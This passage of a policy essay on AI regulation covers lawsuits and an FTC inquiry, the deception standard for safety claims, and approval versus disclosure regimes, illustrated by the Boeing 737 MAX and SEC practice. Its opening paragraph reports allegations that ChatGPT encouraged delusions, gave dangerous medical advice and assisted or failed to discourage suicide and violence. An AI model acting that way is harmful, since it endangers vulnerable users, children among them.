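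Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. To judge these allegations, a court would need to know what OpenAI told the public, what a reasonable parent would have understood by it, and what the company knew at the time.

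The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Brinsa notes that the FTC has not specified the products or the legal theory, and an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC also plans to request information from METR, which assesses AI models, so assessors should expect lawyers to read their reports as evidence.

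Under the law that the FTC enforces, a company deceives consumers if a statement or omission about something important is likely to mislead a person acting reasonably. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so tests run afterwards don't count. The evidence required depends on several factors, including the harm a false claim would cause. A company that advertises a particular level of support, as in "tests prove", must have at least that level.

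This comes closer to a standard of proof than anything in SB 53, and it gives developers a reason to word their claims precisely. A developer that advertises "safe for children" has to defend whatever reasonable parents take that to mean, which is a much broader claim than a published rate of harmful answers, measured for stated ages and conditions. Brinsa points out that words such as "isolated" and "monitored" can also become testable claims when they appear in a sales presentation.

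### Disclosure with verification, or approval before release

Disclosure with verification lets a company release a system if it publishes its evidence and allows others to check it, while mandatory approval requires the company to convince a regulator first. The main argument for approval is that it can prevent harm, whereas under disclosure a false statement may be discovered only after someone is hurt. Approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the most information. And disclosure achieves little if nobody with the power to act reads the documents.

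Approval works best when the regulator has a standard to apply, as when an aviation authority rejects an aircraft that misses a stated target. For general-purpose models, Cotra warns that the science is too immature to audit against, and that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. *Trust but Verify* argues that lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait. It proposes using disclosure to gather evidence for later rules. Frequent updates also make approval difficult. Re-examining every update would cause long delays, but if the regulator examined none, its approval would soon apply only to an outdated version of the system.

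The choice between requiring approval and requiring disclosure should probably depend on how well someone can define the use. A delivery robot in three buildings has known hazards, measurable failures and an operator who can keep it within its limits, so requiring approval first seems reasonable. A general model has none of these, so disclosure seems better for now, backed by powers like the European Commission's because a voluntary arrangement like METR's depends on the company's consent. Supporters of approval can fairly reply that some harms would be too large to wait for. Regulators could meet part of that concern by requiring approval for narrower things they already know how to check, such as the security of a model's weights or the isolation of its test machines.

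Approval can also create trust that the evidence doesn't justify. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Its new flight-control system then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that part of Boeing's safety analysis described an earlier design, in which the system could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, while the version in service could move it by 2.5 degrees.

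US securities law guards against a similar misunderstanding. Companies that sell shares to the public must publish audited accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews many of their filings. But it is illegal to tell investors that the Commission has found a filing accurate or approved the shares as an investment. AI regulators could adopt the same rule and state in every approval what they checked themselves and what they accepted from the developer.

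For the delivery robot, an approval might read: "We approve policy 3.2 with braking monitor 1.4 for dry corridors in three named buildings. We chose and observed 2,000 of the 10,000 test deliveries and relied on the developer's logs for the rest. We did not examine the simulator. This approval ends with any software update. It does not mean the robot cannot injure anyone."

If all 10,000 deliveries went well, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The 2,000 deliveries that the regulator saw support a limit of only 15 in 10,000, so a hospital that relies on the lower figure is still trusting the developer's logs.
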